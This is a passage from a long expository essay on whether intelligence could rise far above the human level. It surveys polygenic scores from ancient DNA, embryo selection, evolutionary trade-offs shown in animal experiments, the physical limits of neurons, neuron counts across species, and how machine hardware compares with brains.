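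These are standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence. If the score explains a tenth of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 in the score predicts a rise in the results of 0.74 × √0.1, or about 0.23 standard deviations, which is about 3.5 IQ points. The true change could be larger, since the score misses many relevant variants, or very different, since the variants' effects were estimated in people who went to school. Akbari and colleagues stress that nobody could have measured these traits in societies without writing. The variants that raise the score also overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism.

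In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks calls the polygenic scores the most controversial part of Akbari and colleagues' study. A score usually relies on marker variants that sit near the variants that affect the trait, and the two may not have been correlated in ancient populations as they are now. Findings about recent selection have also changed. Of 38 genetic regions that earlier scans had identified as under selection, 20 failed Akbari and colleagues' test. Not long ago, in *Where are the recent selective sweeps?*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev asked in his newsletter, The Infinitesimal, why researchers had found so few regions under selection in the last 5,000 years. Akbari and colleagues now report hundreds over the last 10,000.

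*Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, however, reports that scores for cognitive traits stayed level or fell slightly between the first modern humans in Europe and the arrival of farming. If both results are right, selection for the variants that raise these scores grew stronger after farming began, presumably because farming changed what was useful. This would weaken the premise that intelligence was rising steadily towards the threshold, but it would strengthen the conclusion that there was room above it, because selection could still raise the scores when conditions changed.

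### How far existing genes could go

The second argument is based on present genetic variation rather than history. People differ genetically in intelligence, and nobody has all the variants that raise it. So the best combination of existing variants must be better than any that has occurred so far.

A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that N places in the genome affect some ability, and that each comes in two versions, one of which adds a small amount *a* for every copy a person has. People have two copies of each gene, so there are 2N copies in all. If the two versions are equally common and independent of each other, a person's total is like the number of heads in 2N tosses of a coin:

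- The average person has N helpful copies and the best possible genotype has 2N, so the gap between them is N*a*.
- The standard deviation is *a*√(N/2).
- Dividing the first by the second puts the best genotype √(2N) standard deviations above the average.

For N = 10,000 this is about 141 standard deviations. Among a hundred billion people, roughly the number who have ever lived, we would expect the highest to be fewer than seven standard deviations above the mean, because thousands of coins almost never all land heads. The chance of 20,000 heads in a row is about one in 10 to the power of 6,000.

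The answer depends on the assumptions, though less than one might expect. If the helpful version of every gene already had a frequency of 90%, the figure would fall from 141 standard deviations to 47. These standard deviations measure only the genetic variation in the ability. If genes account for half of the total variation, 141 of them equal 100 standard deviations of the ability itself.

None of these numbers is a forecast. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so an IQ of 2,200 has no meaning. More seriously, the model assumes that the effects of helpful variants keep adding up, however many a person has. That is a good approximation within the normal range, where people differ by a few hundred helpful copies out of 20,000, but nobody has tested it near the extreme. Two variants that each make brain cells slightly more excitable might both help, but a thousand such variants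 might cause seizures.

Many variants also affect several traits, and those that have long been common may have stayed so because their benefits and harms nearly cancel. A genotype chosen only for intelligence could be infertile or fail to survive. The side effects need not be bad, as the genetic overlap between higher intelligence and a lower risk of diabetes suggests, but the combined side effects of thousands of changes would have to be tolerable.

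Still, breeders have changed some traits enormously. In an experiment begun at the University of Illinois in 1896, repeated selection raised the oil content of maize from about 5% to about 20%, far beyond any plant in the original field. Seed oil content is a much simpler trait than intelligence, but the argument would hold with far fewer than 141 standard deviations. On the model's assumptions, a tenth of that would be twice as far from the average as the most gifted person who has ever lived. There would be no room above present human intelligence only if the genetic effects stopped adding up almost exactly where the human range now ends.

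### Choosing among embryos

Identifying the helpful variants is harder. Children inherit their parents' genes and usually grow up in their parents' homes, so a variant can look helpful merely because it is common in prosperous families. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because chance determines which sibling gets a variant. In a magazine article from UC Davis, Emily Merchant says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev writes that predictions for most traits work about as well within families as between them, but those for behavioural and cognitive traits often work much worse within families.

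These figures now matter commercially because companies offer to rank embryos created by in vitro fertilisation. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and siblings have about half the genetic variance of the general population. If a score captures a share r² of the variation in IQ through the embryo's own genes, choosing the top embryo out of ten should add an average of 1.54 × √(r²/2) × 15 IQ points.

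Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* takes 33% as the share of variation in intelligence that common genetic variants could explain, and puts the upper bound on the gain at about 9 IQ points. Actual genetic scores explain less. Emil Kirkegaard, an enthusiast for embryo selection, reports that a new score from the embryo-selection company Herasight explains 16% of the variation in general cognitive ability in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The gain would be 6.5 points if all of that came from direct genetic effects, but under 4 if direct effects explained only 5% of the variation.

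A contributor to a discussion at The Infinitesimal puts the heritability of IQ within families at 0.14, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for height. At that figure, choosing embryos with even a perfectly accurate genetic score would gain only about 6 IQ points. Herasight's score explains a larger share, 16%, so either 0.14 is too low or part of the 16% does not come from the embryo's own genes. Herasight says its score has improved both within and between families, but it sells the test. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be to be used for choosing an embryo. Children born from embryos chosen this way are also too young for anyone to have checked the predictions against adult test results.

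Embryo selection is therefore poor evidence for intelligence far above the human level. One round picks a somewhat better child from those a couple might have had anyway, and even a 9-point gain is well within the normal range. Going beyond that range would take many rounds of selection, or editing thousands of genes, which would require researchers to understand the genes' effects much better than they do now. The dispute about prediction concerns how easily anyone could find better combinations of genes and has little bearing on whether they exist. Even with a heritability of 0.14, the best genotype in the simple model is more than 50 standard deviations above the average.

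### Does language end the evolution of intelligence?

James Miles, writing in Philosophy Now, reaches the opposite conclusion. He builds on John Maynard Smith, who counted human language as the last of eight major transitions in the history of life; another was the origin of sexual reproduction. Before language, according to Miles, intelligence had a low ceiling, because cleverer primates are better at cheating one another and so can live only in small groups. Language and shared ideas allowed thousands of unrelated people to cooperate. But because culture rather than biology held these groups together, he argues, natural selection had nothing left to act on and could not make anyone cleverer. Miles thinks the same must happen to every intelligent species in the universe, and that aliens will have an average IQ of about 100.

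The last step does not follow. Selection needs only inherited differences that affect how many children people have, and culture often changes which differences matter without removing them. In Hawks's example, digesting lactose became useful to adults only after people began to keep dairy animals, and the genes for it then spread. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on genes affecting immunity and metabolism became stronger in the Bronze Age, long after language had evolved.

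One recent finding fits Miles's account a little better. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* separates genetic variants linked to language, in stretches of DNA that changed quickly in early human evolution, from variants linked to general cognition. Over nearly 20,000 years the score for the language variants stayed flat, so selection may have finished shaping that part of the brain. But the score for general cognition rose, and on Miles's account it should have stayed flat too. The prediction about aliens is safe because of how IQ tests are scored. Testers set the average IQ of their reference population to 100, so any species that wrote its own tests would score 100 on average.

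Even if Miles were right that natural selection would no longer produce better brains, such brains could still be possible. Miles acknowledges this by limiting the claim to what the universe can reach "naturally", and goes on to warn about artificial general intelligence that lacks human compassion. Parents who choose among embryos and engineers who keep the best-performing machines would supply the selection pressure that Miles thinks has disappeared.

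## Why are humans not already smarter? Costs and trade-offs

If existing genes could combine to make much cleverer people, it is odd that selection has not already brought more of those genes together. This is the strongest biological objection to the idea that intelligence could go far beyond the human level. Greater intelligence seems useful for almost anyone who ever lived, and selection tends to spread useful traits that are available. So if more intelligence has not spread, it probably has a hidden drawback, which anyone who tries to raise intelligence should expect to encounter.

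### The challenge and Algernon's law

The evolutionary optimality challenge is a careful version of this objection. It asks why we have not already evolved a proposed improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg apply it to any intervention that "would result in an enhancement", meaning one that makes part of the body or mind work better than its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity. An enhancement need not be desirable, so glands that produced more sweat in the heat would count. In the 2021 version, Bostrom and colleagues ask about a "beneficial" enhancement, which is a harder question because the absence of a useless trait is easy to explain. They compare the challenge to G. K. Chesterton's advice not to clear away a fence until you know why somebody put it there.

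Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, had already proposed a blunter rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes brilliant after brain surgery and then declines and dies. Yudkowsky (2002) restated the rule in a mailing-list message, dropping "major" and adding "probably".

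Gwern uses the law to judge pills people take to think better. A claimed benefit is more believable if the change is complicated, the gain is small, or the change would have reduced fitness in some way that modern people don't mind. Some memory drugs slow the breakdown of acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. A mutation that weakened the enzyme responsible would have much the same effect, and it should have spread long ago if that effect had no drawbacks.

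Two early critics thought that the law overstated what evolution can do. John Clark (1996) pointed out that nature never produced the wheel. Hal Finney (2002) argued that humans have had only about a million years, or perhaps 50,000 generations, since they began to diverge from apes in intelligence. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many generations in six years.

Whether 50,000 generations is enough depends on how many different mutations could produce the same improvement. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that raises fitness by 10%, which is an enormous advantage, needs only 92 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. It takes much longer for the mutation to arise and survive its early generations. A particular one-letter change in human DNA arises about once in every 250 million copies. With an effective population of 10,000, and so 20,000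 copies of each gene, it would appear about once in 12,500 generations, and chance would eliminate it four times out of five. The expected wait is therefore about 60,000 generations, which is longer than Finney's 50,000. But if any of a hundred mutations would have the same effect, the wait is only about 600 generations.

Algernon's law is a good guide to changes that only give the brain more or less of something it already makes, because many mutations can do that, but a poor guide to changes that need one particular mutation or several at once. The law also applies only to changes that are simple for a genome to make. Penicillin is a small molecule that would have saved many lives in the Stone Age, but humans never evolved to make it because that would have required several enzymes that a mould has and humans lack.

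### Too much focus, too much memory

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig applied the same reasoning to drugs that people take to improve their thinking. They argued that more of a mental trait is often worse, because too much of a trait such as concentration can hurt performance even on the task at hand, and improving one ability can damage another.

Their model of the first reason concerns when to stop. Suppose that working on something for t seconds brings a total benefit of 1 − e^(−0.6t), so that most of the benefit comes early, and that switching to the next thing takes five seconds. The average benefit per second is then (1 − e^(−0.6t))/(t + 5):

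| Seconds before switching | Benefit per second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.040 |

The best time to switch is after about three seconds. A drug that lengthened someone's attention from one second to three would help, but one that lengthened it from three to ten would do harm. A graph of performance against attention span is an upside-down U.

The model shows that people can concentrate too much, but not that they can be too intelligent. Faster progress is simply better in this model. If the 0.6 becomes 1.2, so that the person gets through each piece of work twice as fast, the best achievable benefit rises from 0.104 to 0.130 per second.

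Some kinds of fast learning may also have a best level. Slate Star Codex's *Cognitive Enhancers* (2018) describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and collaborators played people the same note repeatedly, then unexpectedly changed it, while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' responses. Half of the people had taken galantamine, which raises acetylcholine. The brain's response to a new note normally fades quickly as the note repeats, but it faded more slowly under galantamine. One interpretation is that acetylcholine makes the brain give more weight to what it senses and less to what it expects. That would help when the world has changed, but not when the new information is only noise, which the brain would then take too seriously.

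Hills and Hertwig cite drug trials that fit the upside-down U. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine raised weaker performers' scores on a word-association test and lowered stronger performers' scores. The second trial had only 16 participants, and chance can produce a similar pattern, since people who do unusually badly in one session tend to do better in the next whatever they have taken. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues ran a more demanding test, giving 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asking them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the stimulants, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but their choices were less well directed and they did no better overall.

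These results are discouraging for smart pills, but stimulants mostly affect alertness and motivation. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a brain with more working memory or better connections could do.

The evidence for the second reason, damage to other abilities, relies more on individual cases. The best known is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit when the psychologist Alexander Luria studied him. Shereshevsky complained that he could not remember faces, because the same face looked different to him with every change of expression. His case illustrates how forgetting detail can help a person to generalise, but it is only one case. Hills and Hertwig also mention savants, who have a spectacular skill alongside severe difficulties, and experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the brain brought out savant-like skills in ordinary people.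 Those experiments were small, and only some participants improved.

Hills and Hertwig's most contested example concerns Ashkenazi Jews, among whom several inherited disorders, including Tay-Sachs and Gaucher disease, are unusually common. In 2006 Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending proposed that people with a single copy of one of these disease genes are more intelligent, just as people with one sickle-cell gene are better protected against malaria, and that selection for intelligence had made the genes common. This remains a hypothesis, though Hills and Hertwig treat it as an established finding. It predicts that carriers should score higher on intelligence tests than relatives who are not carriers, and nobody has shown that they do. Many geneticists prefer the simpler explanation of genetic drift. Ashkenazi Jews descend from a small group of founders, and in a small group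 a harmful gene can become common by chance. Tay-Sachs is also unusually common among French Canadians and Cajuns, who have similar histories. Bostrom and Sandberg presented the intelligence hypothesis in 2008 as a prediction that still needed testing, and Bostrom and colleagues left it out of their updated discussion of such genes.

More intelligent people tend to be healthier, which one might not expect if high intelligence generally had serious drawbacks. In 2011 Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies with more than a million participants and found that people who scored 15 IQ points higher were 24% less likely to die during the follow-up period. Better jobs and education explain part of this. Some people may also carry fewer harmful mutations, which would be good for both the brain and the heart. The finding doesn't rule out drawbacks to going well beyond the present range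 of intelligence, but it suggests that some improvements within that range involve no trade-off.

### Three experiments on animals

Animal experiments provide better evidence than cases of unusual people, because researchers can deliberately improve an ability and then look for anything that got worse.

The most famous of these animals are the "Doogie" mice, which Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues described in *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999). They altered the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps a nerve cell detect when two signals arrive together. It opens only if the chemical glutamate binds to it while the cell is already active. Researchers had already shown that blocking or removing these receptors impairs spatial learning, according to the review *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*. Tang and colleagues instead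 gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a part of the receptor that keeps it open for longer and that normally becomes scarcer as a mouse grows up. At ten days old, the altered mice had the same receptor currents as ordinary ones. By day 18, the currents had weakened in the ordinary mice but stayed strong in the altered ones.

The altered mice did better on every memory test that depended on the affected parts of the brain. They could still recognise an object after three days, and they learned faster which places were dangerous and when a danger had passed. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* found that a more stimulating cage extended their memory for objects to a week but did not further improve their performance on the fear tests.

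Later experiments support the result. Wang, Cui and colleagues found that rats with extra NR2B had better memory (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009). Cui, Jin and colleagues reported that mice with extra NR2B had better working memory (*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, 2011). Tsien co-authored both papers, so neither is an independent replication. The nearest to one is a 2007 experiment by James Bibb's laboratory, in which mice without an enzyme that helps break down NR2B also learned better.

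Two years after the original paper, Feng Wei, Min Zhuo and colleagues found a possible drawback. The altered mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to lasting pain from an inflamed paw. Tsien's team asked in reply whether the mice felt more pain or had just learned more from the injury. The two explanations may not be very different, since long-lasting pain seems to depend partly on the same kind of change in the connections between nerve cells as memory does.

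Strengthening connections can also harm memory itself. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* compared several altered versions of the receptor. Mice whose nerve cells became better at strengthening connections had better memories only if the cells could still weaken connections. Mice whose cells had lost much of that ability had poor memories, even when strengthening was greater than normal. A likely reason is that weakening removes irrelevant connections, which would otherwise drown out what the animal has learned.

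None of this measures all the drawbacks. Laboratory mice have plenty of food and no predators, so one that needed more food or took more risks might still look healthy.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues looked for trade-offs more directly in 2013 by breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9%. Females from the large-brained lines did better at learning to tell two symbols from four in order to find food, though males did not. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and had about 19% fewer young in their first brood. The results were similar in three separate pairs of breeding lines. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that one counting task was weak evidence of better thinking. Later experiments on the same lines found that large-brained males learned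 a maze faster and large-brained females survived better among predators, but large-brained fish died of old age sooner. The same researchers ran most of these later experiments, so a breeding experiment by an independent group would be valuable.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning instead of brain size. They offered flies two fruit jellies to lay eggs on, one of which tasted bitter. Later they offered both jellies without the bitter taste and bred only from eggs laid on the one that had never been bitter, so flies that remembered left more descendants. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter, and they could apply this skill to new foods.

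In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was short, larvae from the better-learning fly populations competed less well against another strain than ordinary larvae did. This happened in all the replicate populations even though the larvae had nothing to learn, so the ability was a disadvantage even when the flies weren't using it. In 2008 Kawecki's laboratory found that the better learners lived about 15% shorter lives. It also found that flies other researchers had bred for long life were about 40% worse at learning when young. Because breeding for either trait worsened the other, the trade-off is much less likely to be a coincidence.

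The guppy and fly experiments support both sides of the argument. Better learning had drawbacks, as the objection predicts. But ordinary populations already had the potential to learn better, and better learning appeared within a few generations once an experimenter made it advantageous.

### The price of a human brain

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. For an adult who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is about 400. A brain 10% larger would need about 40 more, the energy in half a slice of bread. That is trivial for someone with plenty of food, but a forager would have had to find 2% more food every day, including in the seasons when people starved.

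The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Bostrom and Sandberg estimate that it uses 60% of a newborn's energy. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the brain still uses more than 40% of a child's daily energy at about age five, which is also when the body grows most slowly. Human childhood may be so long partly because children do not have enough energy to build a brain and a body at full speed at the same time.

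Anthropologists disagree about how our ancestors got the energy for larger brains. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that they saved energy by having smaller guts, which a richer diet made possible. Kotrschal's guppies fit this idea, but when Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species of mammals in 2011, they found that those with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts. Herman Pontzer and colleagues later measured how much energy people and apes use, and found that humans burn about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees after allowing for body size. So our ancestors seem to have fueled larger brains at least partly by finding and burning more food, which would mean that the total energy available to them could change.

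Birth is the other familiar limit on brain size, but it is less certain than popular accounts suggest. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged the traditional explanation, that a wider pelvis would make it harder to walk. They calculated that a birth canal about three centimetres wider would fit a baby whose brain was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's, and some women already have a pelvis that wide and walk well. They proposed that the real limit is the mother's metabolism. Late in pregnancy she uses energy at about twice her resting rate, close to the most that people can keep up for months, and the baby is born when it is about to need more than she can supply. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips use no more energy to walk or run, which supports the case against the traditional explanation.

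Defenders of the traditional view reply that a pelvis also has to hold up the organs above it, which is harder with a wider opening. They can also point out that the baby fits tightly. If only metabolism mattered, selection should have produced a roomier birth canal, because babies who got stuck often died along with their mothers. Both limits may well apply, and the pelvis may have evolved to be just large enough for the largest baby a mother's metabolism can support.

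Both limits apply to the brain at birth, when it is less than a third of its adult size. They do not rule out a larger adult brain, but such a brain would need more growth during a longer and riskier childhood.

### Answering the challenge for people and for machines

Bostrom and Sandberg think a proposed enhancement can meet their challenge in three ways. They developed these answers for changes to the human body, but each also applies to machines, usually more strongly.

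The first answer is that the trade-off has changed. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. A treatment that made the brain grow slightly more before birth, or for slightly longer in infancy, might be worthwhile now even though it would have been dangerous in the Stone Age. The demands on people have changed as well. A hunter who concentrated on one thing for hours might not notice a leopard, but an accountant can safely concentrate for that long. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that better handling of abstract symbols could be worthwhile even if it used brain tissue that now serves smell or the detection of movement. They are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and until scientists know what else it does, nobody can say whether that trade-off has changed.

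The trade-offs are almost completely different for machines. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which would cost about five cents a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that expected a larger system to be useful could therefore afford thousands of times as much power. A machine's size also isn't limited by the birth canal or by the risk of starving during childhood.

The second answer is value discordance, meaning that people want something other than fitness. Someone may want to be better at mathematics even if it means having fewer children. If this explains why evolution did not supply an enhancement that is good for us, the enhancement should reduce fitness in some way, and Bostrom and Sandberg advise people to work out how before they go ahead. If nobody can think of a plausible way, the real drawback may be a medical side effect that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky was willing to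 accept quite large drawbacks of this kind, and imagined specialists with one extraordinary ability and several weak ones. Such a person would have done badly on the savannah, where skill at chess did not protect anyone from predators, but might add a great deal to what humanity as a whole can do.

Engineers can go further than evolution because they choose what to select for. They can keep whichever program proves the most theorems, whether or not it could survive or reproduce in the wild. But they don't select purely for intelligence either. Customers want answers that are cheap and quick as well as good, so a company that builds for them will often stop well short of the most intelligent system it could make.

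The third answer is that evolution could not produce the improvement. For example, some changes each do harm alone but help in combination, and a genetic engineer could in principle make them all at once. Other improvements need materials that living things cannot make. Cells build with proteins, in water, using fairly weak chemical forces, so no animal has diamond teeth, a titanium skeleton or silicon chips to help it think.

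Chips are therefore the easiest case, but Bostrom and Sandberg add a qualification. Even if evolution could not have used a particular method, the challenge still needs an answer if evolution could have produced the same ability in another way. We do not think at electronic speeds because evolution could not build with silicon. But a very small part of the brain could presumably multiply two ten-digit numbers if it had the right connections, so the lack of silicon does not explain why we cannot do this in our heads. The better explanation is the first one, that until recently hardly anybody needed arithmetic.

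### What a trade-off proves

Even if selection had worked perfectly, it would have given humans the level of intelligence that best served our ancestors' fitness, given the food and time it took and the danger it brought, not the highest level possible. Kawecki's flies had no more learning ability than they needed to compete for food, and they evolved more when Mery and Kawecki made learning more useful to them.

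The objection still holds against simple changes to the human brain. Claims that a drug or a single gene can make healthy people much cleverer without drawbacks deserve suspicion, and the record so far justifies it. The part about food and childbirth doesn't apply to machines, but other parts do. Hills and Hertwig's stopping problem also applies to machines, since a chess program that spends too long on one line of play has less time for the others, however fast it runs. Artificial neural networks have a problem similar to the one with the altered NMDA receptors, because a network that adjusts too readily to new data can lose what it learned before. Making a machine better at one mental ability can also make it worse at another.

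A version of Algernon's law applies even to artificial neural networks. Training improves a network through many small adjustments, so if strengthening a single component made the network better at everything it was trained to do, training would probably have strengthened it already. Engineers who want a much better network usually have to use more computing power, find better data or change the design. Unlike natural selection, they can do all of these on purpose, and they can build one machine for speed and another for depth without having to fit both into one system.

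## Physical limits on brains and on machines

Even with unlimited food and no birth canal to fit through, a bigger or faster brain would still be made of neurons, and physics limits what neurons can do. The science writer Douglas Fox has argued that human brains may already be close to that limit, in *The Limits of Intelligence* and an updated version, Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*.

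A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre called an axon, which passes them to other neurons at contact points called synapses. Fox considers four ways to build a better brain from these parts: adding neurons, speeding up axons, connecting neurons more densely, and making neurons smaller.

### Four ways to build a better brain

Adding neurons makes a brain larger, so signals have further to travel. In most mammals, the neurons themselves also get bigger as the brain does, which spreads them out even more. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only about 60% more neurons, and a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Most primate neurons stay small as the brain grows, so primates mostly avoid this extra spreading. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons.

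Faster axons could make up for the longer distances, but they have to be thicker. Doubling the width of an uninsulated axon doubles the energy it uses but makes its spikes only about 40% faster, because speed rises with the square root of width. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, each of these axons would have to carry spikes twice as fast to keep delays the same. It would need to be four times as wide as well as twice as long, so it would take up 32 times its old volume in a brain with only eight times the volume. Many long-distance axons are insulated with a fatty material called myelin, and their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width. They would need only eight times their old volume, but that still leaves no room for the axons of additional neurons.

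Denser wiring runs out of space even sooner. Connecting every neuron to every other would take about 500,000 links for a thousand neurons and about two million for two thousand, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the links. Large brains instead group neurons into specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that these divisions are mostly a way of coping with size, not a sign of greater intelligence. The few long connections do seem to matter, since a 2009 study of 29 people by Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. But thickening the main bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain would push the halves further apart, and the extra distance would cancel the benefit.

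Smaller neurons would shorten the distances signals travel, but thin axons are noisy. An axon produces a spike when proteins called ion channels open and let charged atoms through its membrane. The channels are so small that heat alone sometimes opens them. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes little difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false spike. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to operate.

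Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Fox that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres. But Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, found that communication breaks down at a lower width, 80 to 100 nanometres. Their simulated axon of 200 nanometres, the average width of one common type of fibre in the cerebellum, still worked, producing about one false spike a second and losing fewer than 1% of real ones. Random variation in spike timing did more damage, reducing the information in each spike from about 3.5 bits to 2.6 over two millimetres.

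The thinnest axons in the brain are therefore close to the limit on how thin an axon can be. The local branches of the main neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average about 300 nanometres across, so they could be somewhat thinner, but they would then be slower and less reliable.

Laughlin expects these obstacles to cause diminishing returns rather than set a fixed limit, with each further improvement taking more energy and space for less benefit. A brain with more of both could therefore still be better.

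Fox also reports the biologist Gerhard Roth's argument that evolution seems to have little left to improve. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement. Roth may be right about the circuits, but if bees and people share them, the circuits do not determine how intelligent an animal can be.

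### Counting neurons

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people but are not more intelligent, so neuroscientists have looked for a better measure than size. They count neurons, especially in the cortex, which handles much of perception and reasoning. Most of the figures below come from a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop, in which researchers break brain tissue down into a uniform liquid, stain the cell nuclei, and count those in a small sample. The figures for mammals are from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The parrot's is from a 2016 study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who counted neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex.

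| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 g | 3.0 billion (predicted) |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw (a parrot) | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

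Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of the elephant's 257 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. The paper suggests that the elephant may need so many there for specialised movement and sensation, such as controlling its trunk.

The figures for whales are in dispute. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has over 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than any other mammal yet studied, including humans. They used an older method, in which researchers count the cells in small windows on thin slices of brain and scale up. An earlier team had used that method to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, four times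 the 2025 count. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the older studies sampled too little tissue, since the minke whale team counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

The new count is more convincing because it covers half a brain and fits the pattern in related land mammals. But it comes from a single minke whale, and the team didn't recount a pilot whale. The table's figure for the short-finned pilot whale is a prediction from its brain mass.

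Even the human figures are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the usual total of 86 billion neurons comes from four men's brains. With so few, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains suggests an average of 61 to 73 billion. The lightest of the five weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. For the cortex alone, the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The lowest individual count was 7.2 billion, below the estimates of 8 to 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, so either that count was too low or people can function with as few cortical neurons as an ape.

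Across species, organisation clearly matters more than size. A macaw's equivalent of the cortex has slightly more neurons than a rhesus monkey's cortex, in a brain less than a quarter as heavy. A baboon has nearly as many cortical neurons as a minke whale, in a brain one eighteenth as heavy. The number of cortical neurons matches apparent intelligence much better than brain mass does, but it isn't a complete measure. The minke whale's neurons have fewer branches than a giraffe's, so each one may do less.

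These comparisons weaken the idea that humans are near a limit on size. Elephants and whales have few cortical neurons for the size of their brains because their neurons are spread out, but primate neurons stay densely packed in larger brains. Under the rule that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for primates, doubling brain mass multiplies the number of cortical neurons by about 1.9. The rule predicts 24.5 billion for humans, about 50% more than the actual count, so the true gain from a larger human brain might be smaller, though it would still be far more than a rodent would gain.

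### Which limits apply to machines?

Some of the brain's limits come from its materials. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres. Other limits come from the energy a body can supply. A one-gigawatt computing site, a size that several companies were building in 2025, uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each. Neither signal speed nor power use measures intelligence, which also depends on what the signals carry and what program is run.

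Machines have the same general kinds of limits as brains. Distance still causes delay, which matters more in faster machines. In a machine that runs a billion steps per second, light in a fibre travels only 20 centimetres per step. Chips also produce heat, which engineers have to remove. Very small transistors are unreliable for much the same reason as very thin axons, because a few atoms out of place can change how they behave. But engineers, unlike evolution, can switch to new materials and designs.

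Machines have advantages besides size. Engineers can copy them exactly. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters, which take up about a terabyte. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can copy that in about 80 seconds, whereas every medical student has to learn medicine from the beginning. Machines can also share what they learn. During training, thousands of chips process different data and combine the resulting changes into one network. Engineers can edit the design by adding memory or replacing a component, and restore a saved copy if the change does harm.

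Brains still seem to use less energy per operation than AI chips, but the comparison depends on how much computing a brain does. In 2020 Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a brain. At the brain's 20 watts, that is 50 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip in 2025, manages about 4.5 trillion low-precision operations per joule, so the brain is about ten times as efficient on this estimate. But Carlsmith considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At the low end the chip would be more efficient, and at the high end the brain would be about a thousand times as efficient as the chip.

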